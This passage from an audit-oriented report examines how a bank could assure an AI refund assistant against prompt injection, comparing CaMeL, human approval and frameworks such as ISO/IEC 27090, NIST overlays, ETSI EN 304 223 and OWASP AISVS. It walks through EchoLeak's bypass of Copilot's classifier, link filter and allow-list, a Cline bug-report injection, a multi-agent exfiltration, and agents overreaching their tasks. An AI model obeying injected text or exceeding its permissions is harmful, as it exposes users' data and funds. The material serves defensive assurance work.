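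Some of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem. Similarly, a bank clerk who sees "refund €180, duplicate charge" can't tell that the request is unusual if the screen doesn't show that it is the customer's ninth refund this month.

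Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe. Hostile emails are probably rare at the bank, so its clerks' situation is closer to that of the testers.

Letting people set rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching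 actions they were asked about. A policy of asking staff about every refund would likewise only postpone the decision.

Outside experiments, people also switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of mishaps with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect. Attackers may also target the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

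Microsoft calls human approval the last line of defence, which seems right, but the bank should not assume that it works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. The bank could put invented refund requests in the queue and count how many its clerks approve. The paper also recommends that reviewers should not benefit from approving, which would rule out a team leader whose bonus depends on closing complaints quickly. Asking for approval less often would also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests for single actions. Plans give people more to disagree with, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

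### Is a safeguard that sometimes fails a control at all?

Three of the bank's five safeguards will sometimes let an attack through. A sceptic could argue that they are therefore not controls:

1. A control keeps a risk within a stated limit.
2. An attacker chooses what to send, and will look for inputs that the safeguard misses.
3. If such inputs exist and attempts are cheap, a patient attacker will find one.
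4. The attacker can then reuse that input until somebody notices.
5. The safeguard therefore does not keep the risk within the limit, and is not a control.

Spam filters show that a safeguard can be effective even if it can be beaten. Some spam always gets through and spammers keep adapting, but organisations routinely treat the filters as controls, and the US government's catalogue of security controls has an entry for spam protection. The filters are acceptable because the requirement is a limit on quantity. If a company wants employees to lose no more than a minute a day to junk mail, a few missed messages do not break the limit.

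The sceptic can reply that a hostile email to the bank is worse than spam, because one success can be worth €200, another attempt costs almost nothing, and the attacker can see from the assistant's reply whether it worked. The attacker may not need to experiment on the bank, because an attack built for one company's model sometimes works on another's. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs took 72 attack scenarios optimised against an older Claude model and ran each ten times against newer models. Without additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded on average 0.09% of the time against the newer Claude models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

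This reply is convincing only against a filter that works alone, because steps 3 and 4 assume that nothing else limits the number of attempts or the loss from each one. The bank can block senders after repeated suspicious emails, cap the monthly total, and compare every refund with the ledger. Each miss then costs the bank a limited amount, and the filter reduces how often that happens. An auditor can test this reasoning by asking what the bank would lose if the filter missed everything for a week. If the bank could bear that loss, the filter's failure rate mostly affects cost. Otherwise, the bank needs another control, because every filter sometimes fails.

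### Why developers may never fully fix prompt injection

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on December 8, 2025, explains why filters and training may never fully prevent prompt injection. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a careless program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database cannot treat the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. Developers can train a model to favour its owner's instructions, mark outside text as data and scan for attacks, but these measures all try to impose a distinction that the model itself does not make.

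David C therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on their behalf. Designers should assume that, in the worst case, an attacker can use the model's tools directly, and should concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what those tools can do. One simple rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the bank's assistant could look up the customer's own transactions and request a refund, but could not grant one. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

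The post also warns against lists of forbidden phrases, which attackers can evade by rewording, and against products that claim to stop prompt injection completely. It recommends detailed logs, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may give early warning.

This argument concerns how current models work and leaves open how small the success rate can become. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against GPT-5.5 without special defences. None succeeded, though the researchers caution that stronger attacks adapted to the target might. An auditor can reasonably accept evidence that attacks on the assistant rarely succeed, but not a statement that they cannot succeed.

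### CaMeL and the price of a guarantee

Some designs rely on software outside the model for the guarantee. The best known is CaMeL, from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. One model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program listing which tools to use and in what order. A second model reads untrusted material and extracts values from it, such as a date or an amount, but has no access to tools. Ordinary software then runs this program, tracks where each value came from, and checks security rules before every use of a tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection reaching the second model can alter a value but cannot issue instructions to the first.

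The bank would have to adapt the design, because its requests come from the same outsiders who might attack it. Its engineers could write the plan themselves, with steps to extract the disputed charge, look it up in the ledger, and refund it if it appears twice. A hostile email might still make the second model extract the wrong charge, but it could not add a payment to someone else's account, and the ledger lookup would catch an invented charge.

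CaMeL makes systems less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks divided among several agents. Success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the first model has to plan how to handle data it has not seen. If the results were the same for complaints, staff would have to take over about 13 more of every hundred even with a strong model. Success might fall less on a routine job such as refunding duplicate charges, since the steps hardly vary.

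The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent included the database text in a request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. An extension that sends instructions and data through separate channels stopped every attack in the researchers' tests, but lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average. An auditor who finds that every agent in a system uses CaMeL therefore still has to examine what the agents send each other.

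### EchoLeak: which controls failed

Controls outside the model can also fail. One example is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. The security firm Aim Security found the flaw, called EchoLeak, in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May and disclosed it in June, and there is no evidence that attackers used it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack step by step.

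The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary request to the reader. Microsoft's injection classifier did not flag it. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential files, followed the instructions, and wrote confidential data into the address of an image on the attacker's server. Microsoft's software removed outside links written in the usual format from Copilot's answers, but missed links written in another format. The employee's browser then tried to load the image without a click, which would have sent the data to the attacker. A list of approved websites should have blocked the request, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request.

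Only the classifier, of these three controls, depended on a model, and it failed as David C would expect, because the attacker had rephrased the instructions. The link removal and the list of approved sites were fixed rules, and they failed because their designers had left something out. These rules were flawed, but being outside the model made them easier to examine and repair. An auditor could have read the list and asked whether any approved service passes requests on to other addresses. Once Microsoft closes that route, it is closed for every wording of the email, whereas an attacker can keep looking for wordings that an improved classifier misses.

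The harm would have been much smaller if Copilot's answers could not load outside images, or if the approved list had left out the Teams service. Keeping emails from outsiders away from confidential files would have stopped the attack earlier. Reddy and Gujral recommend this hard separation, but one of their methods is to put tags around outside text and instruct the model not to obey it. Because this is another model-dependent control, the bank should not count it as a separation.

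### COSO's guidance and the idea of tolerances

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) places controls like these within COSO's 2013 framework, which many auditors already use. It applies that framework's five components to generative AI without adding a new framework. According to *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* (Lamb, 2026), it is meant for managers, risk and security specialists, auditors and boards.

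The control environment covers accountability and competence, so the assistant needs a named owner with authority to change it, and the board needs regular reports. For risk assessment, the organisation starts with clear objectives and considers whether simpler automation would do the job with less risk. It must repeat the assessment before a significant change takes effect. Control activities are the safeguards, with more human checking where errors would do more harm, and with different people configuring the system and approving its outputs. Information and communication requires staff to record inputs, outputs, sources and versions, and users to know the limits of the outputs. Monitoring combines continuous measurement with periodic deeper reviews, such as simulated attacks.

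COSO also sorts uses of generative AI into eight capability types, because the risks depend on what a system does. The bank's assistant falls under most of these types.

| Capability type | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Finding the disputed charge in a complaint |
| Data transformation and integration | Combining the email with account records |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Paying a refund and matching it to a charge |
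| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Carrying out the lookup, refund and reply in order |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Assessing whether a complaint is justified |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Flagging unusual refund patterns, if the bank adds this |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Finding the relevant part of the fee policy |
| Human–AI collaboration | Drafting replies for staff to edit |

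Perhaps the most useful advice is to treat prompts, system instructions and connections to retrieval sources as governed configuration, with a version history, approval of changes and a plan for reversing them. Many organisations would let someone edit instructions more casually than code, but at the bank, a change to the instructions or the fee policy can cause money to move.

For internal control over financial reporting, COSO also defines management as relying on AI when it uses an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control is well designed or works. For example, if an AI system matches accounting entries to documents, management is relying on it when a manager approves the entries from the output alone, but not when the manager repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample and documents the review. When management relies on the system, COSO expects a record of the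 prompt, configuration and model version, the reason for any sampling, an account of how staff resolved exceptions, and enough retained evidence to support the control.

The test also works well for the refund clerk. A clerk who reads only the assistant's summary before approving a refund is relying on the model that the approval is supposed to check, and a hostile email may have shaped that summary. Opening the ledger avoids this reliance. The bank might describe both practices as "human approval", so auditors need to watch what clerks open.

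Finally, COSO suggests that the meaning of "control failure" may need to change. Because generative AI is probabilistic, organisations may rely less on a single pass or fail and more on tolerances, such as acceptable levels of error, data leakage and bias. Tolerances are a sensible way to judge a filter or a clerk, since both will make mistakes, but not the refund cap. Code can reject every refund above €200, so even one refund of €201 among a million correct ones means that something is broken.

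Tolerances are also harder to interpret during an attack. A filter that misses 1% of a varied set of test emails may miss nearly all hostile emails if an attacker finds a wording that gets through and sends only that. The bank would do better to state its main tolerance as a loss, such as the €5,000 a month, and to require that its controls together keep losses within that limit even during an attack.

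## Control frameworks as the yardstick

With a limit of €5,000 a month, the bank's auditors can judge whether losses from wrongful refunds are too high, but not which safeguards the bank should have. To determine that, auditors usually use a control framework, an organised set of controls or requirements that can serve as criteria. Several bodies have published or drafted frameworks that cover AI security, and some suit an audit much better than others.

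### What makes criteria suitable

Applying ICAEW's five characteristics of suitable criteria is harder than listing them. Criteria are relevant if they lead to a conclusion that helps the reader make a decision. The bank's board must decide whether the assistant may keep paying refunds, so a requirement for yearly staff training in AI security helps the board very little.

Criteria are complete if they leave out nothing that could change the decision. *The first real standard for AI security* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a bug report could compromise Cline, an AI coding tool. The bug report's title contained an instruction for the Claude model that read it. The model installed a malicious package, which corrupted files that Cline's build system reuses and made it possible to reach the credentials for publishing new versions. Criteria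 that covered only the screening of incoming text would have been incomplete because they left out the model's permission to install software and the credentials that the attack could reach.

Different auditors who apply reliable criteria to the same facts reach much the same verdict. A rule that the assistant must be "secure" would not produce that agreement. Neutral criteria do not favour a particular result. A model provider's framework would not be neutral if it counted only the attacks that its own model resists. Understandable criteria mean the same thing to the board as to the auditor.

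The international assurance standard lets auditors presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law or from a recognised body of experts that followed an open process, unless something indicates otherwise. Final documents from ISO, the European standards body ETSI or NIST would normally qualify. The presumption does not hold for a sentence that would lead two competent auditors to opposite verdicts. The bank can then add its own criteria, provided that readers of the audit report can see them.

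### What auditors can conclude from each kind of framework

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation handles a subject, including how it assesses risks, assigns responsibility, chooses controls and corrects faults. If the bank meets such a standard, auditors can conclude that it manages the subject as required, but not that the assistant resists hostile emails, because the bank may have assessed that risk carefully and accepted it.

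An outcome framework lists results to achieve and lets each organisation choose how to achieve them. One outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, for instance, is that an organisation defines, enforces and reviews access permissions. The organisation decides which outcomes matter and how far to take them, and auditors can then report which ones it achieved. Two organisations can therefore both meet their targets with very different levels of protection.

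A control catalogue lists safeguards, so auditors can use it to conclude that particular controls existed and worked over a period, which is the conclusion closest to the board's question. However, a catalogue entry usually doesn't specify how well the safeguard has to work, so the bank could have every control on the list and still lose more than €5,000 a month. COSO's guidance on generative AI is more general than a catalogue, and auditors can use the two together.

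### ISO/IEC 27001, 42001 and the new guidance on attacks

ISO/IEC 27001:2022 requires an organisation to assess its information security risks, decide how to treat them, and compare its chosen controls with a reference list of 93. ISO/IEC 42001:2023 applies the same approach to AI, with 38 reference controls on matters such as impact assessment, data quality and the duties of suppliers. No control in either list mentions prompt injection. An auditor would check that the organisation had considered the risk and followed its own decision about it.

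ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats to AI systems, was published in October 2026 after a working group had been developing it since 2022. Until then, a bank could justify leaving prompt injection out of its risk assessment on the grounds that no ISO security standard dealt with it. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a specialist's summary of the standard, it covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection. It gives each about a page, describing the attack, its possible effects, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps attacks to the stages of a system's life cycle and to the assets they affect.

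ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance, not requirements, so the bank cannot pass or fail it. It is most useful to an auditor who is checking the bank's risk assessment. If the bank claims to follow ISO/IEC 27001 but the assessment omits prompt injection, the auditor can now ask why the bank left out a threat that ISO's own guidance describes. IsecT points out that ISO/IEC 27090 concentrates on deliberate attacks and largely disregards design flaws, bugs and insiders. For example, an assistant that mixes up two customers with the same name would leak data without any of the attacks it describes.

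### NIST's profile and overlays

NIST is adapting two of its existing documents to AI, and neither adaptation is finished. The Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which sorts outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies three focus areas across these functions. "Secure" is about protecting AI systems, "Defend" about using AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" about resisting attackers who use AI. Only "Secure" bears directly on whether the bank's assistant is safe, though the bank's security team might want all three.

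The draft deliberately does not define AI, so that it stays useful as the technology changes. Its examples range from language models to search engines and expert systems. This breadth suits a planning document, but an audit needs a fixed subject, and two auditors could disagree about whether the profile covers the rule-based program that sorts the bank's incoming email. NIST took comments on the draft until January 30, 2026. Participants at a workshop that month raised the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. NIST's project page, under the new name *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

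The other project is a set of overlays for SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. It can select controls, change their wording, fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, and add explanation. NIST proposes overlays for five use cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The bank's assistant would probably need both the generative and the single-agent overlay, because it writes replies and also moves money. NIST does not require organisations to use the overlays.

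No draft of either overlay exists yet. As of October 20, 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, has only a concept paper from August 2025 and a discussion outline from January 2026, which deals with predictive AI. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for one use case in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, NIST (2026) planned drafts of an introductory volume and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June, and the final series in 2027 if resources allow.

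The outline gives some idea of how NIST intends to proceed. NIST adds explanation to all 11 sample controls, fills in a value for one, and doesn't change the required wording of any. The value specifies scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses. An auditor could easily check the first two, apart from disputes over what counts as "significant", but would have to accept the bank's own choice of interval.

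The page's title uses a new name. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so NIST renamed the overlays on October 20 and now also calls the profile the Cyber SI Profile. It did not change earlier documents. Audit reports should give both names, because a director who reads that the auditors used the "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems" could easily think the overlays are for technology far more advanced than a customer-service assistant.

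### Requirements that auditors can already use

The AI Controls Matrix, which the bank already uses to assign responsibilities, now has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, four more objectives than before, and a questionnaire of 320 questions (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Its Model Security domain contains 13 controls for threats such as poisoning, prompt injection and model theft. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* lists this domain among the changes in v1.1, but according to Bregkou it dates from v1.0. A supplier that assessed itself against the older version should therefore already have answers about these controls.

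The matrix also comes with instructions for auditors, which make it more useful in an audit than a list of controls alone. For the control on agents' boundaries, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tells the auditor to request a list of agent roles, the interfaces each may call and the actions each may take. The auditor then checks that technical measures enforce these limits and that someone investigates violations. Under the guidelines, auditors should also adapt the steps and use professional judgement because the technology changes fast. This is sensible advice, but it gives auditors more room to reach different conclusions.

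ETSI published EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, as a European standard in December 2025. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted with it. It builds on a code of practice from the UK government, which planned to align the code with the standard, according to Wired-Gov. The standard sets out 13 principles across five phases, from design to disposal, each with short provisions addressed to named roles. ETSI counted 72 provisions in the specification that preceded the standard. The bank would be a "system operator" because it runs the assistant, and a "developer" because it built the program around the model.

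Some provisions are easy to audit, such as the requirement that developers and operators publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a security flaw. An auditor can look for it on the bank's website. The standard also separates what organisations "shall" do from what they "should" do, and an auditor can fail the bank only on the former. This distinction is harder to apply when provisions overlap. Under one provision, developers shall keep an audit trail covering the lifecycle management of prompts. Under another, they should have a log of changes to system prompts. If the bank has a general record of its prompts but no log of each change, one auditor might call this a failure and another a missed recommendation. Auditors should agree on how to read such provisions before they start. ETSI has a companion specification on assessing conformity, TS 104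 216.

OWASP, a non-profit community that writes guidance on software security, takes the need for consistent verdicts more seriously than the other publishers. The *Preface* to an early draft of its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* states that requirements are written so that testing, inspection or audit can objectively validate conformance, and that they exclude "subjective or aspirational guidance". The standard is now at version 1.0, with 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and a minor update is in development. It leaves governance and risk management to other frameworks. A companion wiki suggests audit steps, tools and evidence for every requirement. Requirement numbers can change between versions, so OWASP advises people to cite the version as well, a practice that would also help auditors.

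A requirement can be easy to verify and still demand little. One requirement is to "verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule". Two auditors would almost certainly agree on whether the bank had a schedule and followed it, but a schedule that replaced the credentials every ten years would pass.

OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels. It recommends Level 2 for customer-facing systems and personal data, and Level 3 for regulated industries and high-value targets. The bank's assistant fits both descriptions, so the auditors and the bank should agree on the level before the audit. Otherwise, the bank may claim after seeing the results that it had only aimed for Level 2.

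FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, is developing a catalogue for generative AI that may soon give banks a more specialised option. Its assessment requirements treat user queries and retrieved data as untrusted input.

The table applies four of the five characteristics to each framework. It leaves out reliability, which depends on the exact wording and so is easier to judge on a single risk.

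| Framework | Relevance to the refund decision | Completeness | Neutrality | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Indirect, through the bank's management of risk | Broad, but the bank chooses the controls | The bank decides which risks to accept | Auditors know them well; directors may mistake a certificate for proof of security |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | High, since it describes the attack | Deliberate attacks only | No obvious bias | About a page on each threat |
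| Cyber AI Profile | Mainly the "Secure" area | Broad, but still a draft | The bank sets its own targets | No definition of AI; two names |
| SP 800-53 overlays | Low until the generative and agent volumes exist | Two sample documents | The bank sets many of the values | Familiar control numbers; two names |
| AI Controls Matrix v1.1 | High | The widest coverage here | The publisher also runs a scheme based on it | Separate guidance for each role, much jargon |
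| ETSI EN 304 223 | High | Whole life of a system, in little detail | Operators may apply their own risk tolerance | Short and fairly plain |
| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | High for technical controls | Omits governance on purpose | Favours no supplier's product | Written for specialists |

The recurring problem with neutrality is that the organisation under audit sets its own limits. This is hard to avoid because risk tolerance differs between organisations.

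### One hostile email, seven answers

A customer's email that contains a hidden instruction to refund €180 is an example of prompt injection. Prompt injection is still first on OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, so a framework for AI security should address it specifically.

| Framework | What it asks the bank to do | Would two auditors reach the same verdict? |
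|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Assess the risk, choose a treatment and carry it out | Yes on whether the bank followed the process; no on whether the treatment is good enough |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Consider advice on detecting and mitigating prompt injection | No verdict is possible, since it sets no requirements |
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Secure AI systems against adversarial inputs | No, because "secure" has no measure |
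| SP 800-53 overlays (predictive outline) | Check incoming data for system-level commands | Not applicable yet to a generative assistant |
| AI Controls Matrix v1.1 | Validate input (AIS-09), set boundaries for agents (AIS-11), enable the model to distinguish instructions from data (AIS-15) | Mostly on AIS-11; doubtful on AIS-09 and AIS-15 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks; grant only the permissions it needs | Doubtful on attacks; mostly on permissions |
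| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | Screen tool responses for hidden instructions; require human approval of high-impact actions | Yes on whether these controls exist; no on how much they catch |

Auditors are likely to agree about permissions. If the assistant's job is to answer one customer at a time but its account can open every customer's record, it has more access than it needs under either ETSI's provision or the matrix. Auditors could still disagree about less clear cases, such as whether the assistant needs to pay refunds itself when it could prepare them for a clerk.

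Auditors are much less likely to agree about resistance to attack. ETSI's provision that systems must "withstand adversarial AI attacks" sets no numerical threshold. Suppose an AI assistant receives 500 hostile emails and four of them trigger a refund. A strict auditor would say that the assistant failed to withstand four attacks, while a lenient one would say that it withstood 99.2% of them. Another provision in the standard states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls. This favours the lenient reading, but the provision does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

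A deeper problem is that AIS-15 asks for mechanisms that enable the model to "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and system instructions, when current language models have no such separation inside them, as David C argues. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to look for markers around user text, separate message roles for system and user, and the removal of text that resembles instructions. Even with all of these in place, the bank's model might obey a hostile email. The bank would therefore pass an audit that only inspects the design but might fail one in which the auditor attacks the assistant.

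AIS-09 requires validation of input "according to organisational policies", so its precision depends on the organisation's own policies. The control is precise if the bank's policy sets a limit on how many hostile emails the filter may miss, but almost any filter passes if the policy only requires hostile input to be filtered. The guidelines partly make up for a vague policy by calling for periodic red teaming that includes attacks in several languages and formats, and for evidence that the bank acted on the results.

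Auditors would also have to interpret OWASP's requirements. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, which Beard wrote for the assurance firm LRQA, describes the screening requirement as part of the chapter on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. The bank would have to meet this requirement if the assistant fetches emails through such a connection. If the bank's program passes emails directly to the model, the auditors would have to rely on the general chapter on input validation. They would also have to decide whether a €180 refund is a "high-impact" action, since the amount is small for the bank but an attacker could repeat the refund a hundred times.

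### Adding the missing measure

The bank can make most of these requirements suitable by writing more specific versions for its own system. For AIS-11, it might write: "From January to June, the assistant's account could open only the record of the customer whose email it was answering, and program code rejected every refund above €200." Two auditors with the same settings, code and logs should reach the same verdict on that statement.

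The filter's success varies, so its criterion needs more detail. It should specify the set of test emails, the version of the assistant, the number of attempts and the highest acceptable miss rate. The bank's risk specialists should work out that rate from the €5,000 limit, allowing for the other controls.

These additions can make suppliers harder to compare. A customer who knows the AI Controls Matrix can compare two suppliers that both report against AIS-09, but not if each has written its own version with a different test. The report should therefore give the published control next to the bank's version, so readers can see what the bank added. Publishers could help by agreeing on common test sets, although attackers would study those sets too.

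### What the gap studies found

McIntosh and colleagues' 2024 study, which Orpak relies on for existing standards, examined the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and COBIT 2019, a framework for governing information technology. The researchers analysed the documents using language models and human experts, and compared their content with the opportunities and risks of language models. ISO/IEC 42001 gave the fullest support for the opportunities, but all four needed improvement on the risks. This method can show that a framework's text omits a risk, but not that organisations using the framework suffer more attacks.

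In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Madhavan and colleagues tried to measure such gaps in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a UK toolkit on AI and data protection, and the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They identified 136 concerns and scored them with their own measures, such as the share of risks a document leaves unaddressed. By their count, NIST's framework left about 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the UK toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved.

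These percentages are less exact than they look, because they depend on which concerns the researchers listed and how they scored them. The three documents are general guides to managing AI risk, and NIST expects organisations to take their security controls from elsewhere. The findings are a good reason not to use any of the three as the only criteria for a security audit, but they are weaker evidence that the documents fail at their own purpose.

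Bregkou reports a newer comparison, in which the Cloud Security Alliance checked how far other frameworks cover each of its own 247 control objectives. These frameworks included ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's risk framework, AIC4 (a catalogue from Germany's federal security office) and AIUC-1 (a certification standard for AI agents).

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | 210 | 34 | 3 |
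| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 (second quarter of 2026) | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework with its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

The comparison can show what the other frameworks lack relative to the matrix, but not what the matrix lacks, and the organisation that made the comparison also publishes the matrix. A result of "no gap" does not mean that the wording is equally precise. ISO/IEC 42001 has far fewer controls than the 145 objectives it fully covers, so many of the matches must pair a broad requirement with a specific one. An auditor who relied on the broad requirement would have less to test.

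Large gaps can also be intentional. Of the 104 full gaps in AIUC-1, 97 concern matters such as physical security and staff vetting, which that standard leaves to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. The other seven concern AI itself. They include AIS-15, the secure storage format of models, and tests of how the organisation responds to AI incidents. The Alliance rates the alignment of both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 as "high", even though AIUC-1 fully covers 28% of the objectives and ISO/IEC 42001 covers 59%, so the counts are a better guide than the ratings.

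Publishers of control frameworks have filled many of the gaps in coverage since 2024. ISO now describes the main attacks, ETSI has a European standard, and the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP have catalogues with audit steps. But most of the new material is in separate documents, so a bank that applies only ISO/IEC 27001 has gained little from it. NIST's overlay for generative AI is still missing, and there is no common measure of how well a probabilistic control has to work. Such a measure matters more to an auditor than another list of threats.

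### Extend the old frameworks or write new ones?

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues for extending existing controls to AI systems because the security of these systems depends heavily on the computers and networks around them. Many organisations also already apply SP 800-53 and have processes for planning and assessing its controls. At the bank, the assistant's access permissions, refund cap and logs are ordinary security controls. The auditors know how to test them, and a new framework would mostly rename them.

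Extending existing frameworks also limits the number of overlapping lists. A model provider with a thousand business customers doesn't want to answer a thousand different questionnaires, and a supplier that can choose among many frameworks may choose the one it passes most easily. The security training organisation SANS describes MOSAIC, an effort to coordinate AI security initiatives. The OWASP AI Exchange has built a shared taxonomy for it that links terms and controls across standards. These links help auditors find related requirements, but linked controls may still differ in what they require.

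The case for new frameworks is that old controls can carry over old assumptions. In its predictive outline, for example, NIST explains a control on unauthorised commands by saying that systems should parse incoming data to make sure it contains no system-level commands, much as they detect SQL injection. That may be reasonable for a predictive system that reads sensor data. If NIST applied the same idea to generative AI, the bank would have to find commands in ordinary prose, where a hostile instruction can look just like a customer's request. David C warns against this comparison with SQL injection.

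New frameworks have also arrived sooner. The Cloud Security Alliance released its matrix in 2025 and revised it in 2026, and OWASP finished version 1.0 of its standard, while NIST has yet to publish a draft overlay for generative AI. But if a catalogue changes during the year, the bank and its auditors may work from different versions, and results become harder to compare from one year to the next.

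In practice, the two approaches are closer than the debate suggests, since both publishers appear to see little need to rewrite existing rules for passwords and data centres. The AI Controls Matrix contains all of the Alliance's older cloud security catalogue and adds AI controls. AIUC-1 covers AI agents and relies on existing standards for the rest.

There is a stronger case for extending existing frameworks to cover everything outside the model, including the controls that most dependably limit the bank's losses. New requirements are necessary where a control depends on how the model interprets text, because older catalogues were written for software that can keep commands and data apart. In the bank's assistant, the controls that need new requirements are mainly the system instructions and the injection filter. The auditors could use SP 800-53 or ISO/IEC 27001 for the permissions, the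 cap and the logs, take the input and agent requirements from the AI Controls Matrix or OWASP, and add the bank's own limit on missed injections.

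## Audit procedures: what an auditor inspects, asks and repeats

The bank's auditors can now test a criterion covering the assistant's access to customer records and the €200 refund cap from January to June. To conclude that the bank met it, they need audit evidence, which is any information that supports or contradicts that conclusion. An engineer's statement that the cap worked is evidence, but a log entry showing that the code rejected a €250 request is better evidence, for reasons auditors knew long before language models.

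### How much evidence, and how good

Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and appropriate if it is relevant and reliable. The amount an auditor needs depends on the risk and on how the control works. Checking a permission setting once covers every email the assistant received while that setting was in force, but seeing a filter catch one email shows very little about whether it will catch the next.

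Relevance depends mostly on how well the evidence matches the criterion. If the auditors test the refund cap in July, the result is relevant to March only if they can show that nobody changed the code in between. Reliability depends on where the evidence came from. Auditors generally trust what they obtain themselves more than what the bank gives them, and documents more than spoken statements. A screenshot of the assistant's permissions might come from the wrong system or the wrong day, so it is weaker than an export that the auditor makes from the live settings. Collecting more weak evidence does not make it reliable. If ten engineers say that the cap works because the same colleague told them so, their statements count as only one piece of evidence.

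In the 2014 edition of SP 800-53A, its guide to assessing security controls, NIST expected assessors to compile evidence that the organisation had implemented its controls correctly, that the controls operated as intended, and that they produced the desired outcome. Generative AI makes the outcome the hardest of these to establish. Even if the bank installed its email filter correctly and runs it on every message, the filter may still miss hostile ones.

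### Four procedures and NIST's three methods

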